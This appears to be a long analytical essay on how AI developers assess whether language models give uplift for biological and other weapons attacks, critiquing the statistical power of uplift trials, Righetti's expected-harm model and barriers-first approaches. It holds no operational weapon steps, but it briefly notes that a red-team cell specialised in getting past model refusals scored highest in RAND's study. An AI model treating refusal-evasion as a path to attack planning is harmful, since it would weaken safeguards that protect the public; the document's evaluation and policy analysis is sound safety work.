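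*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by Romero-Severson and colleagues, argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. In their view, nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should describe in detail how the model changes what people do. Such descriptions are valuable, particularly for working out why a model helped. But developers face a yes-or-no decision whenever they choose safeguards for a release, and they cannot learn from a description of ten people at work whether the next ten would have done as well with a search engine.

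### The early studies

In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which about three groups of non-scientist students questioned chatbots and obtained relevant dual-use information. The exercise had no control group, so it could not show how much of this information the students would have found without the chatbots.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, randomly assigned 15 red-team cells, or small teams, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Each cell had up to seven weeks, with a limit of 80 hours per member, which is much closer to a real project than most later trials. According to AI CERTs, a certification provider that summarised the results, plans made with a model scored an average of 0.22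 points lower on a nine-point viability scale (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about two times in three.

RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The word "measurably" matters because, even with 15 cells split as evenly as possible, the researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about one and a half standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If the cells' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the models would have had to add more than two points on the nine-point scale. The study therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely for those models, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

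OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger and more detailed, with 50 experts and 50 students assessed on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty at each of the five stages. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by an average of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive.

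The post's title presents that result as a finding of no effect, which is a common mistake. With 25 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2 points in scores, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 1.6 points, before any correction for multiple tests. A true gain of 0.88 points would usually go undetected.

Small trials also give unstable results when they do find an effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison table that lists Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 with eight to ten people per condition and an uplift of 2.53 times. That is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, whereas the uplift of 1.82 times given in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is below it.

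### The Amazon and Nemesys trial

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, published a much larger trial in July 2026. They tested a pre-release model in four weapon domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams", each apparently a single participant. (The group sizes they list add up to 531.) For the biological domain, participants needed to have completed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have a degree in the life sciences. Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice, and more skilled people because they could already manage without it. This selection fits the question about novices and known threats, but it leaves out experts, who gained most in OpenAI's trial.

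Each participant received a scenario that specified the attacker, weapon, target and budget, and wrote a plan for the remaining steps. There were three groups. In biology, the 45 people in the crossover group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine, then returned on another day and revised their plans for four hours with the model. The other two groups took part for a single day. The 45 people in the control-only group planned with the search engine, and the 49 in the model-only group had the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues call the design a randomised trial and say they tried to balance prior experience of language models across the groups, but they give no details of the random draw.

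The design separates two ways a model might help. The researchers measured generative uplift, their term for help with creating a plan, by comparing the 49 model-only plans with the 90 first-day plans from the other groups. They measured revisionist uplift, or help with improving a plan, by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans. The revision comparison has a serious weakness, because no group revised its plans without the model. Anyone who gets four more hours and a fresh look at a draft will probably improve it, so some of the apparent uplift may come from the extra time.

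The grading was more careful than in any of the earlier studies. Two technical experts and two operational experts, with backgrounds such as terrorism research or law enforcement, independently rated every plan. If the ratings from either pair differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert also rated the plan, so each plan had four to six ratings. The experts did not know which plans involved the model, and session staff removed any accidental mentions of it. A practised reader might still recognise prose shaped by a model, although a common form and a first-person style made this harder. The experts rated each step as if all earlier steps had succeeded, and did not mark participants down for writing in brief notes.

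The technical experts scored each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, while the operational experts estimated the chances of completing it and of being caught. Both groups also rated the whole plan. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if at least one measure shows, in both comparisons, a gain that is significant at the 5% level after Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the scale.

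| Domain | Participants | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | No | 69% |
| Biological | 139 | No | 19% |
| Radiological | 120 | Yes | 68% |
| Nuclear | 135 | No | 26% |

In biology, 19% of the plans made or revised with the model (about 18 of 94) reached expert level, well above the 10% at which Gupta and colleagues count a model as giving expert-level instruction. This share does not show whether the model provided uplift, because Gupta and colleagues rated only model-assisted work on this scale, leaving no matching share for people who had just a search engine. In the chemical domain, 69% of plans reached expert level even though the model produced no material uplift, so the two measures can differ widely.

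For the radiological domain, Gupta and colleagues report significant technical gains in creating plans but mention no matching gain in revising them, although their rule requires both. If revision did not improve, the radiological verdict is stricter than the rule. Acting on the verdict was probably still right. Amazon added safeguards aimed at the problem and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds.

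### What the biological groups could have detected

Whether the negative result in biology is reassuring depends on how large a gain had to be for the trial to detect it. The rubric has 29 measures for a biological plan: five ratings for each of five steps and four for the whole plan. Suppose the correction covered all 29, so each test needed p below about 0.0017. Suppose also that marks on the 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 2 points and that a person's marks on the two days correlated at 0.5. If the tests are treated as ordinary comparisons of averages, the approximate chance that a single measure would pass is as follows.

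| True gain in both comparisons | Passes for creating a plan | Passes for revising a plan | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38% | 50% | 22% |
| 1.5 points | 86% | 95% | 83% |
| 2 points | 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

The study counts a gain as material if it is at least 10% of the scale, or 1 point. If a model raised scores by exactly that much on one measure, the trial would miss it about four times in five. The trial reliably detects gains of about 1.5 points or more, or about 2.2 points if the standard deviation was 3 instead of 2. A gain on several measures is more likely to be detected, because a positive result on any one of them is enough. The biological result is therefore good evidence against a large average gain across novices' plans, but rather weak evidence against a gain just above the 1-point threshold.

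A developer can use the same figures to work out what result would rule out material uplift. For creating plans, the 95% range would extend about 0.7 points either side of the measured difference, before any correction. A measured gain of less than 0.3 points would therefore exclude a true gain of 1 point on that measure. Gupta and colleagues report that biology showed the least worrying uplift of the four domains, so the trial may well support this stronger claim for some measures. Stating these ranges would be more useful to readers than stating "no material uplift".

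Requiring both comparisons to show an effect reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, requiring both would reduce false alarms from 5% to 0.25% but raise missed effects from 20% to 36%. The actual changes are somewhat smaller because both comparisons include the crossover group's first-day plans, so chance variation in those plans shifts both results in the same direction.

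The bigger problem with requiring a gain in both comparisons is that a model can help people create plans without helping them revise plans, or the reverse. Gupta and colleagues found that the two comparisons changed significantly in opposite directions in at least one domain. An attacker can use the model in whichever way works, so a misuse assessment would more naturally count a material gain in either comparison, with a correction for testing two. The best defence of requiring both is that the extra time spent revising contaminates the revision comparison too much for it to stand alone. That is a reason to add a group that revises with only a search engine, or to rely on the cleaner comparison for creating plans, since it is hard to see why that result should need confirmation from a less reliable one.

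### Averages and the few who gain most

All these calculations concern the average participant, but a biological attack takes only one successful person. Suppose 5 of the 49 people in the model-only group gained 5 points each, enough to turn a poor plan into a good one, and the other 44 gained nothing. The average would rise by about half a point. Under the assumptions above, the rule would almost never flag this model, although one novice in ten had made the kind of improvement the assessment is meant to detect. The rank-based tests that Gupta and colleagues used do not help, because they depend mainly on how many people move up the ranking and very little on how far the best ones move.

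An average can also hide the fact that the model lowered some participants' scores. If a fifth of participants followed confident but wrong advice and lost 2 points, another fifth gained 2 points, and the rest were unaffected, the measured uplift would be zero.

A larger trial does not fully solve this. Nobody observes the same person's mark both with the model (Y₁) and without it (Y₀), so even a huge trial yields only two separate distributions of marks. These show whether the model produced more excellent plans than the baseline did, but not whether it lifted ordinary people to that level or pushed people who were already good slightly further. A crossover design observes each person twice, but this mixes the model's effect with the effects of practice and time.

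A more suitable measure is the share of plans that pass a mark set in advance, such as the score at which experts consider a plan workable. But if few plans pass, the trial needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 8%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group, before any correction for other tests. The biological groups in the Amazon trial had between 45 and 49. Researchers can also check whether some people gain more than others, such as those with more practice using AI. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming these subgroups beforehand and checking that they are large enough, because searching the data afterwards will nearly always turn up some group that seems to have done well.

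AI CERTs reports that the highest score in RAND's study went to a cell that specialised in getting past models' refusals. This could be a sign that skilled users benefit greatly, or it could be luck, since each of the 15 cells had a one-in-fifteen chance of coming first at random. Testing more cells of that kind would help to settle the question, but nobody can now do that with a model from 2023.

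### Recruits, short sessions and outdated models

Better statistics cannot fix a trial that studies the wrong people or the wrong task. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of this kind, and discussed 16 of their studies, six of them on biology. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The interviewees described nine kinds of difficulty, and several of these are a bigger problem for the comparative view than a shortage of participants.

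Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for these studies, so they recruit students and professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. A participant who gets bored after four hours can stop and still be paid, while a determined attacker would keep working. McCaslin and colleagues point out that incentives can dramatically change how well participants perform. But Paskov and colleagues note that larger rewards for good plans also give the control group a stronger reason to cheat.

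Cheating is unusually easy in these trials. A participant who is supposed to use only the internet can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas a patient in the control group of a drug trial normally cannot buy the experimental drug. Search engines now include AI as well, so the control group may get some help without trying. If a fifth of the control group secretly got the model's full benefit, a true gain of 1.25 points would appear as 1 point. Interviewees suggested using locked-down laptops, or promising not to penalise participants who admit to cheating, so that researchers can exclude those participants' data. These measures work best in short, supervised sessions, which is one reason trials tend to be short.

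Short sessions may make uplift look larger or smaller than it is. A chatbot saves time, so it can look valuable when everybody has six hours but make little difference when everybody has six months. People also need practice to get the most out of a model. One interviewee expected little uplift for people completely new to AI, who might do much better after six months of learning to use it. Developers want to know about a model's future users as well as its present ones, but a trial measures only what people can do with it on the day.

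Researchers also have to narrow the task before they can mark it, which makes it less realistic. In the Amazon trial, every participant given the biological task planned the same attack, with the same agent and target. This made the plans comparable, but it removed the choice of what to attempt, which is the first stage of OpenAI's pathway and needs no equipment. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes the study left out. Covering more routes requires more scenarios, each with its own participants.

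AI development can also outpace rigorous trials, which can take months or years from design to publication when the task is long. A provider may change the model partway through without telling the researchers. One interviewee saw a model start refusing far more requests between the study's design and its launch, and the researchers could no longer get the earlier version. Developers can prevent this by guaranteeing a frozen version for the length of the trial, but newer models may still replace the one under test. Repeating a trial also requires new participants each time, whereas rerunning a benchmark does not.

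The release of newer models affects positive and negative results differently. If a trial finds that an older model gave novices material uplift, a more capable successor with the same access will probably give at least as much, so the finding stays useful. A finding of no uplift can become outdated with the next release. Since most of the planning trials in biology have found no significant effect, much of the evidence that people cite against the precautionary approach could become outdated in this way. There are exceptions on other tasks. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026), listed by Gupta and colleagues, reports that 57 novices with access to recent models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks. This effect is large, but the study measured the accuracy of answers to tasks, not the quality of attack plans.

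Supporters of the comparative view may reply that these are reasons to run better trials, and that benchmarks and expert opinion share most of the same problems and lack a control group. That seems right. A developer who claims uplift needs a comparison, and no other method provides one as cleanly. But this does not mean a developer should wait for a positive trial before applying safeguards, because affordable trials would miss many of the effects that matter, and their results would describe a model that customers no longer use. Paskov and colleagues advise policymakers to look for agreement between several studies with different designs, and to add methods such as forecasting when the question changes faster than researchers can run trials.

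Even a perfect planning trial would only compare written plans. Nobody carried out the plans in these studies, and nobody should, so the marks reflect what experts believe would happen. The experts' estimates varied widely. For biological plans made with the model in the Amazon trial, the technical experts put the average chance of successful delivery at 7%, while the operational experts put it at 25%. Their estimates for mass casualties were 2.6% and 19.6%, respectively.

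Gupta and colleagues compared these figures with past plots. In a database of 89 biological plots whose perpetrators apparently intended to release an agent, 23 led to actual use, so they set the benchmark for delivery at 26%. No plot caused 100 or more casualties, but four caused at least ten, so they set the benchmark for mass casualties at about 4%. Using the lower of the two expert averages, they found that the model fell below both benchmarks. If they had used the operational experts' figures, the model would have been just below the delivery benchmark and far above the one for mass casualties.

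## Turning test results into an estimate of expected harm

The experts' percentages in the Amazon trial describe what would probably happen if somebody carried out a plan. They don't cover how many people would try in a year or how many would die if one of them succeeded. People who favour risk estimation want both numbers, because a developer can't work out from an uplift figure alone how much harm a model would add or how much it is worth spending to prevent that harm.

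Suppose a model doubles the chance of success for two kinds of attack. Attackers attempt the first kind 100 times a year, succeed 1% of the time without the model, and kill five people when they succeed. The model then adds an average of five deaths a year. Attackers attempt the second kind once every fifty years, also with a 1% chance of success without the model, but a success kills a million people. The model then adds an average of 200 deaths a year, forty times as many as for the first kind, although the uplift is the same.

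### The formula

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines the expected annual harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. P is itself the product of the chances at the successive steps of the pathway. The harm due to AI is the difference between two versions of this product, summed over all kinds of attack:

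added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Values marked 1 are with AI, and values marked 0 are the baseline. The paper also scales the result by how widely available the model is.

AI could raise any of the three terms, and the increases multiply. If a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, expected harm quadruples. An uplift trial provides evidence about P. It cannot measure N, and it provides little evidence about h unless the task includes designing something worse than what already exists.

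Expected harm can be the same for many small losses as for one rare catastrophe, but an estimate is harder to check when it depends on rare catastrophes, as it does in biology more than in cybersecurity. In the paper's illustrative cyber calculation, public access to a very capable model adds about $68 billion of harm a year, 73% of it from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. An analyst could compare that forecast with the following year's crime reports. For biological attacks, nearly all the expected harm comes from events that will probably not happen in any given decade.

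### Six steps from a scenario to a number

The most developed procedure for filling in the formula is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues. It has six steps:

1. Analysts choose scenarios that represent the wider range of risks, each defined by an attacker, a target and a means of attack.
2. They build a risk model for each scenario, which breaks the route to harm into events with their own probabilities.
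3. They estimate the baseline, meaning the value of every parameter with little or no use of AI.
4. They select indicators, such as benchmark scores, that track the abilities relevant to the scenario.
5. They estimate uplift by linking each indicator to a parameter. A question to a specialist might be how likely a novice is to complete a certain step with the help of a model that scores 60% on a certain test.
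6. They combine the parameters, with their uncertainty, into an overall estimate of risk.

The fifth step, connecting a test score to harm, depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues use a modified Delphi process, in which specialists give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

This takes a lot of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the six steps to cyberattacks, but the nine cybersecurity experts in its Delphi study covered only one scenario. For the rest, the researchers experimented with language models in place of the experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The researchers could draw on threat intelligence and past incidents for their baselines, both of which are much scarcer in biology.

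### A worked example in biology

The fullest public example in biology is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Righetti estimates how much more likely an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years, would become if an uplift trial gave a certain result. He considers only attacks by one to five people who are not acting for a state or a terrorist organisation. The calculation excludes states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, so he suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from models at that capability level.

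The calculation multiplies six parameters separately for each of three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM field (called graduates below), and everyone else. An arrow in the table marks a value that changes in the AI scenario.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
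| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million of those able who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

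The quality of the evidence varies widely between rows. The number of people comes from US education and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world. The estimate of deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics. For laboratory success, Righetti found only one earlier published estimate, which gave novices a 0–5% chance and highly skilled people 55–75%. A survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for PhDs. As a rough check, he also calculated what error rates in other technical work would imply, and got 0.02% and 13%. He settled on 1% and 20%.

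Willingness to attack is even harder to estimate. Known biological plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year. Recorded plots to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti uses as a comparison, suggest about 0.1. His value of 0.03 lies between the two. He gave less weight to the survey because some answers were so high that he suspected respondents had misread the question.

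He estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three rough judgements of 40%, 50% and 80%, which gives 16%, and rounded the result up to about 20%. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts.

The scenario assumes two tests have given worrying results. In an uplift trial, the share of graduates who complete a demanding virology procedure within three months is 10 percentage points higher among those with a model. In a planning exercise, graduates with a model produce attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's red-team study. Teams with only the internet averaged about 3.5 in that study.

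| Output | Baseline (90% range) | With AI, before safeguards (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | About 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the probability of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to try. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by the American government, the 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $100 billion a year. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But 12,000 is an average over possible futures. In about 99 years out of 100 nobody would die in such an epidemic, and in the remaining year millions of people could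 die.

He also calculates a worse scenario, in which AI or another technology helps attackers find a virus more dangerous than the known ones. The annual probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because each epidemic would kill more people.

### Simulation and the rounded values

Multiplying the numbers in the parameter table gives about twice the published expected deaths. The baseline values give an annual probability of 0.16%, close to the published 0.15%, but about 4,000 expected deaths instead of 2,000. The AI scenario values give an annual probability of 1.14% and about 28,000 expected deaths instead of 14,000.

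The published outputs come from a Monte Carlo simulation. Each parameter has a range of plausible values, some more likely than others. A computer draws one value at random for each parameter, multiplies the values and records the result. Righetti ran this 100,000 times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range is what remains after removing the lowest and highest 5% of results.

Medians and averages differ when a distribution has a long upper tail, as the distribution of epidemic deaths does. Righetti gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths and a lognormal shape, meaning the distribution is symmetrical when plotted by factors of ten. This gives a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. His central value of 2.5 million therefore looks like an average, while the published 2,000 is a median. Multiplying the baseline values with 1 million in place of 2.5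 million gives about 1,600 deaths, which is much closer to the published figure.

A cost–benefit calculation needs the average number of deaths rather than the median, because the worst cases account for most of the deaths. If the simulated outputs are also roughly lognormal, their ranges imply averages about four times the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The headline figure of 14,000 expected deaths may therefore be well below what a cost–benefit calculation on these assumptions should use.

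Some of the mismatch comes from inconsistencies in the report. Its summary tables label the third parameter as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed. The tables also give 33% for graduates in one place and 26% in another, and for others they give a laboratory success rate of 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in one. Using 33% instead of 26% raises the multiplied probability in the AI scenario from 1.14% to about 1.4%. This change is small compared with the 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, but it is large enough that the decimal places in 1.14% mean little.

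### What drives the result

The trial result accounts for less than half of the sevenfold increase. Making the changes one at a time, and multiplying the central values again after each, shows where the rest comes from.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
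| PhDs' success doubles and others' rises tenfold | 0.69% | 4.2 |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% | 7.0 |

The imagined trial would measure only the change in graduates' success. Righetti assumes that a model able to help graduates this much would also help PhDs and others, and that more people would attempt an attack if they expected it to work. Both assumptions are reasonable, and leaving them out would probably understate the risk. But the trial result alone would be evidence for roughly a tripling.

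The planning exercise does not change any of the numbers. In the baseline, the few graduates who succeed in the laboratory are unusually able, so Righetti expects them to cope well with practical obstacles too. With AI, graduates of more ordinary ability would also succeed there, and he assumes the model's planning help roughly makes up for their lower ability. A model that helped in the laboratory but not with planning would therefore add less risk than the scenario estimates.

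The ten points may not carry over in full either. Participants in a three-month trial have reasons to stay to the end, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of the people who put a month into such a project would still be working on it after three months, and that the share halves with each further doubling of time. If only that third gained the ten points, graduates' success would rise to about 4% instead of 11%. This could be too low, because people who worked for longer might gain more than ten points and a helpful model might persuade others not to give up. Still, the dropout rate matters for the design of trials. In the survey, people who work for at least a year account for 63% of graduates' present chances of success. A model that speeds up only these few people adds much less risk than one that lets people succeed within three to six months.

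At baseline, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. In the AI scenario, graduates account for about 60% and PhDs for about 20%. This shift supports the usual focus on novices when assessors ask what a model would change, but a novice trial provides almost no information about most of the existing risk.

The uncertainty and the increase come from different factors. The 90% range for willingness to attack spans a factor of 100 for both PhDs and graduates, and so does the range for deaths. The range for graduates' laboratory success spans a factor of 40, and the range for the number of graduates a factor of four. A perfect uplift trial would remove the uncertainty about laboratory success, but not the larger uncertainties about willingness and deaths. Intelligence agencies may be able to narrow the range for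 willingness, since public records miss many plots. For one toxin, known incidents in the United States imply about 0.3 attempts a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above 10.

Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises much more when he increases graduates' laboratory success and their willingness to attack together than when he increases either alone. Raising only laboratory success, to 10%, leaves median expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only willingness, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000. Raising both puts them above 100,000. Developers test whether models help with laboratory work but hardly ever whether they affect willingness to attack, so they have evidence on only one of the two parameters whose combination would matter most.

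### The missing indicator

Righetti's result is conditional because he assumes a trial outcome and works out what would follow. Setting a threshold for real models requires an indicator that shows when a model has reached it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, applies the six steps to biology to look for such an indicator, but sets no threshold because no existing test is adequate. The indicator would have to be unsaturated, validated across companies and informative about the full pathway.

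| Candidate | Does it still separate models? | Who has validated it? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Several organisations | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | OpenAI, with an outside firm | Ideation |
| Troubleshooting of published procedures | Only just | More than one organisation | Planning and laboratory knowledge |
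| Troubleshooting of unpublished procedures | Yes | One developer | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Sequence prediction and design | Yes | One developer | Design |
| Expert uplift trials | Not applicable | One developer | Nearly the full pathway |

Each candidate fails at least one requirement. The uplift trials come closest to covering the full pathway, but outsiders cannot repeat them and companies have no common design. The paper attributes such trials to Anthropic alone, but the Amazon trial appeared in the same month. That trial does not fill the gap, because it measured written plans and used its own scale and rule. Saturation has probably worsened as well. OpenAI may retire some tests after Astra's results, and the July paper must have counted at least one of them as unsaturated.

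Cybersecurity has a better candidate indicator, because testers can count how often a model completes all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No model before 2026 had done so. The paper can therefore propose a cyber threshold at the point where a model first completes the attack reliably, without relying on its estimate of harm. Nobody could safely or lawfully run the biological equivalent from start to finish, so any indicator for the full biological pathway will have to combine separate measurements with expert judgement.

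For biology, the paper describes what a threshold might look like once the evidence exists. Specialists would estimate the uplift at each step, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the ratio of P with AI to P without it exceeded a value fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. Most of the uplift would have to come at the steps that now hold attackers back, since models already score well on the early, informational ones.

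Using the 90th percentile is quite cautious. Suppose the specialists' median estimate is an uplift of 1.2 times, with a 90% range from 0.6 to 2.3. The 90th percentile is then about 2, so the model would be at the threshold even though the specialists thought a small effect most likely. If they disagreed more, the same median would put the model over the threshold. This may be the right policy when mistakes could do so much harm, but a model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable, because the specialists had become less certain.

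Murray and colleagues had expected the evidence in biology to be too thin to support a numerical estimate. A consortium working under the EU AI Act on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is trying to supply the missing evidence. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium, and SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, handles the risk modelling. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks to the two organisations for a standard way of eliciting uplift estimates step by step, which companies could then share.

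### Estimates without an attack record

The most serious objection to these estimates is that nobody can check them. A weather forecaster who keeps misjudging the chance of rain will be found out within months. But no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, and that record is compatible with almost any estimate in Righetti's range. If the annual probability were 0.02%, there would be a 99% chance of fifty years without such an epidemic. At 0.15% the chance would be 93%, and even at 1.4% it would be 49%. An increase caused by AI would be just as slow to show up. If the annual probability rose to 1.05% tomorrow, there would still be a 90% chance of no such epidemic in the next ten years.

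More simulation does not help with this, because extra draws only show more precisely what the assumptions imply and add no information about the world. It also cannot correct for a dependence between parameters that the analyst has left out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a danger because it has been in the news, and that missing baseline data are a separate problem when AI adds to an existing risk. Righetti points out that specialists on nuclear terrorism and on laboratory accidents have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

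When people repeat precise figures in a policy debate, they also tend to leave out the ranges. They can easily quote a statement such as "AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000" without mentioning that the ranges are 146 to 35,000 for the first figure and 1,200 to 305,000 for the second. Part of the literature that Righetti reviews therefore recommends a semi-quantitative approach to terrorism, in which numbers accompany a written account of the threat without replacing it.

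Supporters of numerical estimates reply that decisions about safeguards rest on assumptions about harm even when nobody puts numbers on them. A developer that releases a model without biological safeguards has in effect judged that the expected harm is too small to justify them, and one that blocks virologists' questions has judged that it is large enough. Either judgement implies some view of how many people would attempt misuse and how often they would succeed. If those views are left unstated, two experts can argue for years about whether AI is dangerous without discovering that they agree about laboratory skill and disagree about motive. Righetti published an interactive version of his model so that readers can replace any value with their own, and eleven outside reviewers who did so arrived at broadly similar medians.

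This reply is a convincing defence of writing the model down, but a weaker defence of the headline figures. Those figures are not always needed, because a decision often depends only on whether the harm exceeds some level. Suppose the safeguards cost $2 billion a year, mostly in obstructed research, and would prevent half of the added harm. They would be justified if that harm exceeded $4 billion a year, or about 460 deaths at Righetti's value per life. His estimate of 12,000 added deaths could be 25 times too high and the safeguards would still be justified. The same estimate would not justify them if they cost $60 billion a year, or if they cost $2 billion but prevented only 1% of the harm because attackers could turn to another model.

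The comparison between the two cases is also more reliable than either estimate alone, even though their ranges for expected deaths overlap heavily. The number of people, the chance that a release spreads and the deaths per epidemic are the same in both cases, so an error in any of them cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. The sevenfold increase depends on the assumed changes in laboratory success and willingness, and on the mix of the three groups. This ratio may be enough for choosing between two safeguards or deciding which of two models needs more protection. A developer that wants to know whether the risk is acceptable at all needs the absolute figure, for which the evidence is weakest.

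## Physical barriers along the pathway and whether AI lowers them

Righetti's model has one probability for everything an attacker must do in a laboratory and another for the practical obstacles outside it. People who take the barriers-first view would begin by breaking down those two probabilities. They want to know which steps stop people today, and why, before testing whether an AI model makes a step easier, because they think a high test score on a step means little without knowing how hard that step is without AI.

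### Who makes the case

Aidan Peppin, of the AI company Cohere, and 12 colleagues make the argument about physical barriers most fully in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed research on two ways AI might add to the danger: chatbots might help people find information and plan, and biological design tools might help them create something harmful. Either way, harm requires someone to make a physical agent and release it, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory training. Some estimates they cite put the number of people with the necessary skills and access at only 30,000 worldwide. They knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at the later steps.

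Money and staff don't remove these obstacles quickly. The review quotes former scientists from the Soviet weapons programme, who recalled how complicated it was to produce a new bacterial strain. Peppin and colleagues also adapt a 2018 National Academies report's ratings of how hard it is to start five broad kinds of work with pathogens. Three are rated "medium" and two "high". One of those rated "high" is the creation of new pathogens, which takes well-resourced teams with deep expertise in several technologies. Peppin and colleagues state in their caption that AI tools do not overcome these barriers, but the ratings cannot show that because they predate most of the tools.

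The requirements of an attack change slowly, while developers release new models every few months, so one careful analysis of the requirements can be used for many releases. Testers can also use it to identify where a good score would be alarming and where it would hardly matter.

The review goes too far when it concludes, partly from the early RAND and OpenAI trials, that the chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. Those trials found no significant uplift, but both were small enough to miss a moderate gain. Peppin and colleagues are more careful about future models and say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI will add to biological risk.

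The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, makes a narrower argument, which concerns only specialised tools. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, advise the British government to start with scientific literature and expert consultation, and to test such tools only if that leaves a decision open. They have several reasons:

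- The tools differ so much that a test written for a protein design tool would not work on one that assembles genomes.
- Many universities and companies build leading tools, some of them with little computing power, so neither the developer's name nor the size of a training run shows which tools need testing.
- A test may itself be hazardous, because its designers have to work out how to do part of something dangerous.

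Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Nobody is likely to build separate tests for so many tools, but reading about them is feasible, which supports Smith and colleagues' barriers-first view. However, Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear which steps hold attackers back most. This is a problem for the whole view, because an assessor who misidentifies the main barrier will test the wrong thing.

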